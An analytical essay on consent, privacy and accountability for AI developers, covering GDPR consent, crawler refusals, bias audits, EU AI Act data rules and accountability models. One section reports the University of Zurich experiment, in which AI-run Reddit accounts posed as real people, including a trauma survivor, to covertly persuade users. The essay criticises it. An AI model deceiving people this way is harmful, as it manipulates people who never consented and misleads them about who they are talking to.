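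In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2012) criticises privacy self-management, the legal approach that gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. He argues that too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each separately. Many harms also come from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when people disclosed them, and nobody can weigh later uses that they don't know about. Yet consent gives a company permission for nearly any use and leaves the individual responsible for a decision that she was in no position to make.

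Stricter consent rules may not solve this. Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that asking people to agree separately to every purpose produces so many requests that people stop reading them. He cites a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, who found that privacy notices averaged 2,514 words and estimated that reading them would take a person about 201 hours a year.

Solove proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that regulators could overturn. Companies that relied on it would have to obtain it properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. For instance, the company behind a dictation app could not put a user's voice in an election advertisement even if she had accepted an "any other purpose" clause, because hardly any user would expect that. He limits the argument to everyday privacy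 decisions. An actor who negotiates a licence through her agent is much better informed than someone installing an app.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argue that people use consent to waive obligations that others already have towards them. A surgeon normally has an obligation not to cut people open. A patient can waive it for one surgeon and one operation, but she does not thereby waive the surgeon's obligation to operate carefully. Consent therefore depends on obligations that it does not create. If nobody is obliged to leave your voice alone, you have nothing to waive and your refusal makes no difference.

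A recent Japanese ruling shows how courts can supply that background. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that a TikTok account had used an AI imitation of the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda in more than 180 videos. Tsuda had no enforceable agreement with the account's operator. On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan, and held that using his voice without permission, with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringed his publicity rights. It did not order the operator to delete the videos, because the account had already closed. But a company that wants to profit from a well-known Japanese voice now has a legal reason to ask for permission first.

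Consent is still necessary. People who cannot refuse depend entirely on officials to protect them, and officials may be slow or uninterested, as New York City's weak enforcement of Local Law 144 showed. Refusing takes effect before any harm occurs and doesn't require an investigation. Solove himself opposes abandoning consent, because the government would then have to decide in advance whether to allow nearly every use of data, including for people who are happy to trade their data for a discount.

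The power to refuse also lets people bargain. The actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have made deals allowing the company ElevenLabs to replicate their voices. Less famous performers have less bargaining power alone, and some rely on collective agreements. An ordinary user of a dominant service may have none. In 2019 the German competition authority decided that Facebook could not make people accept data collection from other websites and apps as a condition of using it. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the decision as an example of using competition law where data protection consent had become meaningless. Facebook's users needed an authority to give them a real choice, which suggests that individual refusal and regulation work better together.

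### Proving consent under the GDPR

The GDPR connects consent to accountability by placing the burden of proof on the company. Under Article 7, a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it, so it needs evidence that a regulator can examine. Article 5 likewise requires the company to comply with the regulation's main principles and to be able to show that it does. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

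A signature may not be enough to prove consent. Orange România, a telecoms company, kept copies of its customers' identity documents and relied on contracts in which they had supposedly agreed to this. Its sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that such contracts were not sufficient proof, and that Orange had to show that the customers had actively agreed and had understood what they were agreeing to.

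A website's record of consent can be false. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos examined 1,426 European websites that used a common industry system for storing visitors' responses to cookie banners. Of these, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. In closer tests, the researchers found 27 sites that recorded consent after the visitor had refused. A regulator who looked only at the stored records would have concluded that these visitors had agreed.

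The design of a consent pop-up influences users' answers, even when the site records those answers correctly. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the consent pop-ups of 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. They then showed different designs to 40 volunteers as they browsed. Removing the refuse button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

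The study of forty volunteers was small, but a much larger experiment also found strong effects. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They thought the GDPR required notices to list the purposes separately and leave every box unticked, and they estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if shown such a notice.

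People also accept terms that they would surely reject if they read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent of the students accepted the terms, and 98% failed to notice that clause or another about sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency.

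These studies mostly concern choices people care little about, so their findings apply less well to a performer's licence. But they show that a record of a click is poor evidence that someone accepted a practice, especially when the company designed the page to get that click. A company that answers a complaint with such a record should also have to show the notice as the person saw it.

EU governments have proposed two improvements to cookie banners in a package of changes to digital law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), people could refuse with one click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The one-click rule addresses the design that Nouwens and colleagues found effective. But the governments rejected a proposal to make websites obey an automatic signal from the user's browser, which would have spared people most of these requests.

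### Training AI without consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may process personal data under the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or someone else. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The person can object, and the organisation must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.

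The difference is greatest for people who do nothing. A company that relies on consent may not use their data, but one that relies on legitimate interests may. In May 2025, for example, a German court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on legitimate interests and let users object, but anyone who missed the announcement was included by default.

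In one respect, though, relying on legitimate interests can require more accountability than relying on consent. A company that has a person's consent can point to it, but one that relies on legitimate interests has to explain why it needs her data and why its interest should prevail, and a regulator or court can reject the explanation. This is closer to the questioning and judgement that Bovens describes, provided that someone checks the explanation.

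The EU may soon change how this works for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in February 2026, provided there were safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The member states opposed it in April. Industry groups objected in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that mentioning legitimate interests in the law's explanatory text would not give businesses enough certainty. On October 21 the member states reversed their position and adopted a version of the proposal, now called Article 88bis.

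The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can only start then (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). For now the existing rules apply, and companies often rely on legitimate interests for training, although this legal basis is disputed. A separate provision in the member states' text would let sensitive information, such as health data, remain in training data only if it got there incidentally. A company that found such information would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs.

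Critics and supporters of Article 88bis disagree about how much companies would still have to explain. The privacy group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the law would simply assume that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data for AI, even for people who have never been its customers. According to KIberblick, the article keeps the duty to weigh a company's interests against people's own, because it refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests. If noyb is right, companies could train AI without asking people or justifying themselves to them. People would keep a right to object, but could use it only if they knew that a company had their data.

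### When consent adds to accountability and when it replaces it

A regulator can hold a company to the promises in its privacy notice even if customers never meaningfully consented to it. In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission began to treat broken promises in privacy notices as deceptive business practices. Hardly anyone had read the notices, and the few customers who sued over them for breach of contract mostly lost. But the Commission could read a notice, compare it with what the company did and take action. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, therefore argues for keeping privacy notices even where they don't produce meaningful consent.

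Consent adds to accountability when its terms are specific enough to break and someone can discover a breach and act on it. The voice actor's audiobook clause meets the first condition, but she may never hear the advertisement, so she also needs to see records of who used the model or have the right to send someone to inspect them.

Consent replaces accountability when a company can end an inquiry by producing a signed agreement. This is most likely when the terms are broad and the person had no realistic alternative. Companies can also use the agreement to change where complaints are heard. Singh gives the example of arbitration clauses, in which the parties waive a jury trial. An actor who signs one keeps her audiobook limit but must take her complaint to a private arbitrator, and other actors with the same complaint may never hear about the result.

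A forum can prevent the replacement by examining separately whether the person validly agreed to this particular use and whether the company met the obligations that her agreement did not waive. Suppose the actor's publisher had used her voice only for audiobooks but left the model on an unprotected server, where the campaign found it. The publisher would have kept to its licence but would still have to explain why the server was unprotected.

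## Consent and the data that audits need

The voice actor can enforce her audiobook clause only if somebody has recorded who used the model and for what. More generally, to check whether a company respected people's consent, an auditor has to know where the company's data came from, what those people agreed to and what the company did with it. Verma and colleagues call this check a data audit, and note that developers often regard documenting their data as optional and too time-consuming.

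The records that do exist are often wrong. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) reports that dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI datasets, are uneven and often incorrect because contributors supply them with little checking. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A developer that relied on such a listing could unknowingly break a dataset's terms.

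Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) observe in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that audit logs improve accountability but also create privacy risks. An auditor can use a bank's log of its loan decisions to test for discrimination, but a thief who stole the log would learn which applicants had been refused.

### Websites' refusals of AI crawlers

Much of the text used to train language models comes from websites whose owners never signed an agreement to provide it. The closest thing to a record of their wishes is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated programs, called crawlers, may read, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains used in three public collections of training text. It used copies from the Wayback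 Machine, the Internet Archive's library of old web pages, to reconstruct how both had changed since 2016.

Refusals rose steeply after mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google announced names that a site could list in its file to refuse AI training. Sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler held about 1% of the text in the three collections at that time, and 5 to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and news sites were the most likely to refuse.

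The robots.txt files recorded these wishes badly. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that the AI company Anthropic said were not its own, but had not barred its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Other sites prohibited crawling in their terms of service but had no robots.txt file, so a crawler would find no instruction to stop. An auditor who checked only the files would conclude that a developer who crawled these sites had respected their operators' wishes. The files also record the site operator's decision, and on a forum the operator is rarely the person who wrote the posts.

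Many popular sites have continued to refuse training crawlers. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the million most popular websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Companies that want publicity block crawlers less often. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues read the files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that only 18 blocked any training crawler. The researchers' employer sells measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

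Some refusals are now automatic. The New York Times' *Cloudflare introduces default blocking of AI data scrapers* (2025) reported that Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, had made blocking AI scrapers its default setting. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced a further default: from September 15, new Cloudflare customers' sites would block training crawlers on pages with advertisements unless the owners chose otherwise. This protects owners who never look at their settings, but a default refusal, like an empty file, is weak evidence of what an owner wants.

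Refusals aimed at AI companies also shut out researchers. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that sites were blocking nonprofit archives to stop AI companies from taking their text, although more than 10,000 research articles had used one of these archives, Common Crawl. By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, according to Lozo (2026). In June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that 340 local news outlets were blocking the Archive. Longpre and colleagues' study of consent relied on the Archive's copies of old robots.txt files and terms of service, so anyone who repeats it in ten years may be unable to establish what these outlets permitted in 2026.

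This damage is avoidable because the newspapers object to a use of their articles, not to archiving itself. Longpre and colleagues recommended letting owners refuse particular uses instead of particular crawlers. Cloudflare has moved in this direction by sorting crawlers by what they do, but none of the eleven categories Lee and Becker list is for archiving or academic research.

### How refusals can hide discrimination

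An audit for discrimination needs more sensitive personal data than an audit of consent. The auditor has to compare results between groups, and so must know each person's sex, ethnicity or other relevant trait, which people may not want to disclose.

The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics had promised to follow. American federal agencies adopted it in 1978 and generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice has an "adverse impact" on a group. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job. A ratio above 0.8 may also count against the employer if the gap between groups is statistically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may be due to chance if few people applied.

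Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through an automated tool. The tool selects 50% of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 35% of the 2,000 in group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70, so the tool fails. But suppose the auditor is allowed to count only applicants who consent. In group A, 60% consent whatever their result. In group B, 60% of the selected applicants consent but only 40% of the rejected ones do.

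| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Selected | 4,000 | 700 |
| Rejected | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| Selected and willing to be counted | 2,400 | 420 |
| Rejected and willing to be counted | 2,400 | 520 |
| True selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Selection rate in the audit | 50% | 44.7% |

In the audit's data, 420 of the 940 applicants from group B were selected, a rate of 44.7%. The audit reports a ratio of 0.89, and the tool passes.

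Statisticians call this a selection effect. Whether people appear in the data depends on the result the auditor is trying to measure. Rejected applicants from group B may distrust the company or want nothing more to do with it, and each one who drops out raises the group's measured selection rate. A modest difference in consent rates can change the audit's outcome. If 60% of the selected applicants in group B agree, the tool passes if fewer than about 48.5% of the rejected ones do. The error can also go the other way. If the tool selected half of each group, but 60% of group B's rejected applicants and only 40% of its selected ones agreed, the measured ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.8.

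Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, since a million applicants would produce the same ratio. Reweighting the data doesn't help either. The company knows everyone's result, so the auditor can see that 60% of all selected applicants agreed but only 55% of rejected ones did, and can give the rejected applicants who agreed extra weight. The ratio still comes out at 0.89, because this correction assumes that rejected applicants were equally reluctant in both groups. An auditor who made no assumption about the missing people, and knew only that group B had 2,000 applicants, would have to report a ratio somewhere between 0.39 and 1.84, and an employer is unlikely to pay for such an imprecise result.

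Auditors can test the tool without asking applicants for personal data by using matched pairs of invented applications, but these tests can miss a disadvantage that arises from differences in real applicants' schools or work histories.

Audits of American lenders sometimes rely on assigning applicants an ethnicity that they did not choose to disclose. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex, and if someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender must fill in the form based on the applicant's appearance or surname. Lenders may not ask for this information for most other loans, so regulators have estimated ethnicity from surnames and addresses. These estimates are less accurate for Black Americans, many of whom share surnames with white Americans.

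### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's GDPR generally prohibits organisations from using sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception, but an auditor who relies on it may lose data on rejected applicants from group B. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act therefore let providers of high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, use sensitive data without consent where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

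The provider of a hiring tool is usually a software company, and the article gave no permission to the employer that used the tool. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to the providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

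The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the extension and kept the condition of strict necessity. It gives the example of biased scoring tools that shut people out of public permits or licences. It took effect on July 27, the IAPP reports, and is a separate law from the unfinished changes to the GDPR. The permission now stands in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which sets several conditions:

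- The company must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and control and document who sees them.
- It may not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- It must record why it needed the data.

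The employer in the example could now test its tool with any data it lawfully holds on applicants' ethnicity, without asking for each applicant's consent. But the article gives the employer no power to make applicants state their ethnicity, so those who leave the question blank are still missing from the test. The article also doesn't require employers or the makers of lower-risk systems to look for bias.

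The conditions suit internal checks better than independent audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops an outside auditor from seeing the files, so the auditor would have to accept the company's calculations or find a way to verify them without the data. A company might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but such an auditor would be less independent. Deleting the data protects applicants but prevents anyone from repeating the test later.

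### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Companies sometimes invoke privacy to keep auditors out. In 2020 researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanations for showing them. The researchers published the data on political advertisements in a database, the Ad Observatory, so that journalists could see who was paying to reach whom.

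In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected data about people who had not installed it or consented, and that Facebook was acting in line with the privacy programme required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that they collected nothing about volunteers' friends. The people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their advertisements. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and recommended it to its users. Samuel Levine, then at the Commission, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

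Facebook's appeal to privacy was largely a pretext. The company had some reason to be careful, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom were only friends of someone who had installed a quiz app. But Facebook could have dealt with that risk by inspecting the extension's code, as Mozilla did. The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, and advertisers who pay to address the public can hardly expect their ads to stay secret.

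Europe's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data, a right the NYU team lacked. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other newspapers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that the deleted conversations might show users getting ChatGPT to reproduce their articles. OpenAI called the demand speculative and said the order forced it to break its privacy promises to its users. Some users tried to join the case to object, but the judge denied their requests.

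The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the newspapers wanted 120 million, but then argued it should hand over only the relevant conversations.

Keeping conversations that users had deleted overrode their decision to withdraw them, but erasing them would have destroyed evidence the court might need. OpenAI also had an interest in losing evidence that might be used against it, but its users' loss of privacy was still real. The parties could reduce that loss by using a sample, which can show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles without anyone keeping every conversation indefinitely. Removing names protects users less than it might seem to, since people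 tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, employers and marriages in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to measure how well AI can persuade people. Starting in November 2024, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed the other user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from past posts. Nobody on the forum knew until the researchers told the moderators the following spring.

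The researchers said that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, that they had reviewed every comment before it appeared, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The moderators answered that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI and that its members had not volunteered for an experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The team's draft had reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

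People probably argue differently when they know that their opponent is a machine, so consent and realism did partly conflict. But useful research did not require deceiving strangers. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people to debate either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had basic personal information about its opponent, which the participants had supplied themselves. A debate arranged by researchers is less natural than a forum, but obtaining consent justified some loss of realism. The Zurich team obtained neither consent nor results that anyone could use to hold an AI company to account, because its results were unpublished.

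### Auditing data without seeing it

Cryptographic methods can let an auditor learn a result without seeing the personal data behind it. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. For example, to count the rejected applicants in group B, each such applicant's device could split the number 1 into two parts, say 734 and −733, and send one to the auditor and the other to a civil rights group. Either number alone looks random, but the two organisations can each add up the numbers they received and combine their totals to get the correct count. To protect the applicants' privacy, they must not secretly pool the individual numbers. Boston employers have used a similar method to measure pay gaps without revealing their payrolls. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) showed in *Blind Justice* how to check a model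 for bias while people's sensitive traits remain encrypted.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) applies this to training. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its dataset and model without disclosing them, and then proves that it trained the model on that dataset. When an auditor asks a question, such as whether the dataset contains a certain photographer's pictures, the developer publishes the answer and a proof that it was calculated correctly. The photographer could then check whether the developer respected a refusal of consent, without seeing anyone else's work. But the proof cannot show that the dataset was complete and accurate. If the rejected applicants of group B are missing from it, the developer can still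 produce a valid proof that the ratio is 0.89.

Researchers have more recently tried to make private audits practical. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) run safety tests inside a sealed part of a processor, which issues a signed statement of what it ran. The developer can keep its model secret from the auditor, and the auditor can keep the test questions secret from the developer, if both trust the hardware. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) have a platform release a privacy-protected dataset once instead of answering an auditor's repeated queries. Either approach might let an outsider check for bias without the access that Article 4a forbids, though no court has ruled on this.

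These methods hide the inputs, but a published result can still reveal information about one person. If a company reports ten rejected applicants from a small ethnic group one day and eleven the next, anyone who knows who applied in between learns that this person was rejected. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It requires that adding or removing one person change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy people give up. At an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether any one person was included.

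For a count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most one, so the distribution needs a scale of 1/ε and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, regardless of the group's size.

In group B, with 700 selected out of 2,000, an error of 14 moves the selection rate by 0.7 percentage points and the ratio by about 0.014, so the tool would still clearly fail. In a group of 30 applicants, of whom the tool selected 10, the same error could easily make the published number 24, a selection rate of 80%, or −4, which is impossible, and nobody could tell from such figures whether the tool discriminates.

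The smallest groups are therefore the hardest to audit, and they may include the people with most reason to fear both discrimination and exposure. New York's rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An epsilon of 1 would cut the typical error for the 30 applicants from 47 percentage points to about 5, but it would weaken each person's protection by raising the factor from 1.11 to 2.7. Pooling ten years of similar applicants would achieve the same accuracy with the stronger protection, but the first applicants would wait a decade for the result. If the applicants agreed or the law allowed it, an auditor bound to secrecy could instead read all 30 files and report only whether the tool treated the applicants fairly.

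## Who may call an AI developer to account: those who gave it power or those it affects

When an auditor finds that a hiring tool is unfair, people disagree about who is entitled to receive the report and act on it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, trace such disagreements to the difference between the delegation model of accountability, in which power-holders answer to those who gave them power, and the participation model, in which they answer to those they affect.

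In the delegation model, power is legitimate only if the people who handed it over consented to do so, and only while it serves the purpose they gave it for. Abusing power means breaking their trust, for example by exceeding the authority of an office. The participation model starts instead from the principles that nobody knows and cares about your interests as well as you do, and that people should be treated as equals. So when people have to decide something together, each should have an equal say.

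Each model has two versions, depending on whether power-holders follow instructions or use their own judgement.

| | Participation: they answer to those affected | Delegation: they answer to those who empowered them |
|---|---|---|
| Power-holders follow instructions | Direct democracy: they do what the people affected told them to do | Principal–agent: they do what those who empowered them want |
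| Power-holders use their judgement | Populist: they gain further power if the people affected approve of the results | Trustee: they faithfully perform the duties of their office |

A judge is a trustee. The government that appoints her may not tell her how to rule, and she sometimes has a duty to rule against it.

Under both models, voters may hold a national government to account, because they delegate power to it and are also affected by it. At the World Bank, those who delegate power and those it affects are different groups. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and the major financial powers control its board. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign after he antagonised the US government, which Grant and Keohane say is appropriate under the delegation model. But a farmer who loses land to a dam the Bank paid for is badly affected and has delegated nothing to it. Making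 the Bank "more accountable" could mean giving the US Treasury tighter control or giving the farmer a say, and the second reform would weaken the Treasury's control.

### Shareholders, customers, governments and bystanders

An AI developer can face the same conflict. If its new model is very good at finding security flaws, its directors may have to choose between releasing it now and spending six months on safeguards first.

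The shareholders entrusted the company with their money, so under the delegation model the directors answer to them. Customers have delegated much less, but they can take their business elsewhere, which Grant and Keohane call market accountability. Both groups may want the AI model now. Criminals could use it to break into the network of a small hospital with outdated software, which has neither invested in the company nor bought anything from it. The hospital has one of the strongest claims to a say under the participation model but none under the delegation model. The government partly fits both models, since it gives the company its legal existence and represents many of the people at risk.

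Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. A law that made it easier for shareholders to dismiss directors would therefore make this developer more accountable to them, but could make the hospital less safe. Giving hospitals a legal right to vote on the release would protect them better, but would make the directors less accountable to the shareholders whose money they were risking.

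Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, gives a reason to take the claims of affected people seriously. A loan applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give, so the bank and the developers of its scoring model have power over her. If she cannot hold them to account, they dominate her even when they treat her well, as a benevolent dictator dominates his subjects. Maas recommends external audits and systems designed to let people contest the results. However, the argument covers only people whom a system directly assesses, so it does not extend to the hospital.

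Counting everyone affected creates the opposite problem. Grant and Keohane observe that this would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They suggest narrower definitions, such as the people subject to a particular rule, and weaker forms of participation, such as a right to comment before a decision. The developer might have to notify hospitals and answer their objections before releasing the model. This would be practical but would not give the hospitals an equal say.

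### Judging a decision from a distance

Grant and Keohane think people often overlook one advantage of delegation. When an official has a defined power, everyone knows whom to blame for misusing it, and people who did not take the decision can judge it without being implicated in it. Suppose a developer's users vote to let its chatbot recommend doses of medicine, and the chatbot then recommends a dangerous one. Users who voted in favour would be judging their own decision, and the company could point that out. If the directors had decided alone, the users could demand their resignation without admitting a mistake of their own.

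A defender of participation can reply, from the model's own principles, that the directors knew and cared less about the users' health than the users did, and that dismissing the directors afterwards does not help someone who has already taken the wrong dose. The users could still blame the company for carrying out their decision badly, for instance by failing to test the chatbot's arithmetic.

Delegation can also leave it unclear whom to blame. *Delegation and accountability* (2011) presents a formal model in which a politician who delegates a decision can gain some plausible deniability, and voters can be better off if legislators have less freedom to delegate. Directors who leave a release decision to a safety committee could similarly say that they only took its advice.

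The argument from distance works best for people who can remove the power-holder, as voters can at the next election. The hospital is about as distant from the developer as anyone could be, but its detached judgement does not affect the directors' jobs.

### Surrogates for people too weak to impose sanctions

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein addresses this weakness in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). Standard accountability depends on sanctions, but weak parties usually cannot impose them on strong ones, and this inequality is unlikely to disappear soon. Rubenstein therefore describes a second-best arrangement, surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts on behalf of the weak.

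Dania (2021) explains in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* that a surrogate can set standards, gather information or impose sanctions. In 1997, for example, campaigners collected evidence of working conditions in Nicaraguan garment factories. An American television programme broadcast it, and several companies, including Nike and Reebok, admitted responsibility. The factory workers could not have reached those companies' customers by themselves. In the AI case from Cologne, a consumer organisation asked the court to stop Meta from training on people's posts, which spared individual users the cost of suing.

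Under surrogate accountability, the weak lose control over whoever acts for them. In one of Rubenstein's examples, campaign groups sanction the World Bank for failing to protect Chinese peasants from the effects of its projects, but the peasants cannot sanction the campaign groups and nobody delegated authority to them. The weak may also lose the explanation, because a company has most reason to justify its conduct to whoever can hurt it. Rubenstein concludes that surrogate accountability is usually inferior to standard accountability.

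Acting for people without asking them also raises a problem of consent. Stone (2021), in *Who Has the Power to Enforce Private Rights?*, describes a common assumption among moral theorists that others should not enforce a person's rights unless she authorises it. Guttel, Harel and Lavie (2018), in *Torts for Nonvictims*, argue for letting third parties sue, because victims often lack the information to sue or have strategic reasons not to, and wrongdoers then escape liability. Their argument is strong where victims don't know that they are victims. A candidate rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot authorise anyone to complain about a bias she cannot discover. Once a third party has found the bias and can contact her, it has less excuse for acting without her permission.

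A surrogate can do serious damage. In 2010 the US Congress required companies to show that minerals in their products had not contributed to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two campaign groups, the Enough Project and Global Witness, helped write the provision. According to Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), many academics and activists, including Congolese ones, predicted that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. This seems largely to have happened, though the Enough Project disagrees. Congolese organisations estimated that the law had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million people, including the miners' dependants.

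Rubenstein contrasts this with a report on Ghana's health insurance that Oxfam commissioned jointly with three Ghanaian organisations. Ghana's insurance authority attacked the report, but later changed how it counted the people covered and arrived at a much lower figure. Critics of such groups often ask who elected Oxfam. Nobody elected the campaigners in either case, so Rubenstein thinks it is better to ask whether a group misuses its power.

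Surrogates can also press for ways for people to complain for themselves. Lall argues in *Making Global Governance Accountable* that international institutions are more likely to set up complaints systems and transparency policies when dense networks of campaign groups put pressure on their most powerful member states. A campaign against an AI developer could likewise seek a complaints body that the hospital could use without the campaigners' help.

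### Who reviews the reviewers

If the hospital relies on a campaign group or a regulator, somebody has to check that the group or regulator does its job, and somebody has to check the checker. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) studies this regress mathematically. It represents an organisation as a set of points, with an arrow from each reviewer to each person reviewed. Nobody may review themselves, and the arrows must join all the points into one network, regardless of the arrows' direction.

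Their first theorem is that everyone in a finite organisation can have a reviewer only if some of the arrows form a cycle. If everyone has a reviewer, you can move from any member to her reviewer, then to that reviewer's reviewer, and so on without stopping. Because the organisation is finite, you must eventually return to someone you have already passed. An infinite organisation could avoid a cycle by having member 2 review member 1, member 3 review member 2, and so on for ever. Monarchs tried to avoid one by claiming to answer to God, who needed no reviewer.

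A cycle can be too small to help anyone else. Bendor and Swistak imagine that Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar. Each of these Roman leaders now has a reviewer, but the three can protect one another, and nobody else can call them to account. Bendor and Swistak call a group of two or more, smaller than the whole organisation, an oligarchy if it meets three conditions:

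1. Someone in the group reviews each person outside it, directly or through intermediaries.
2. Nobody outside the group reviews anyone in it.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

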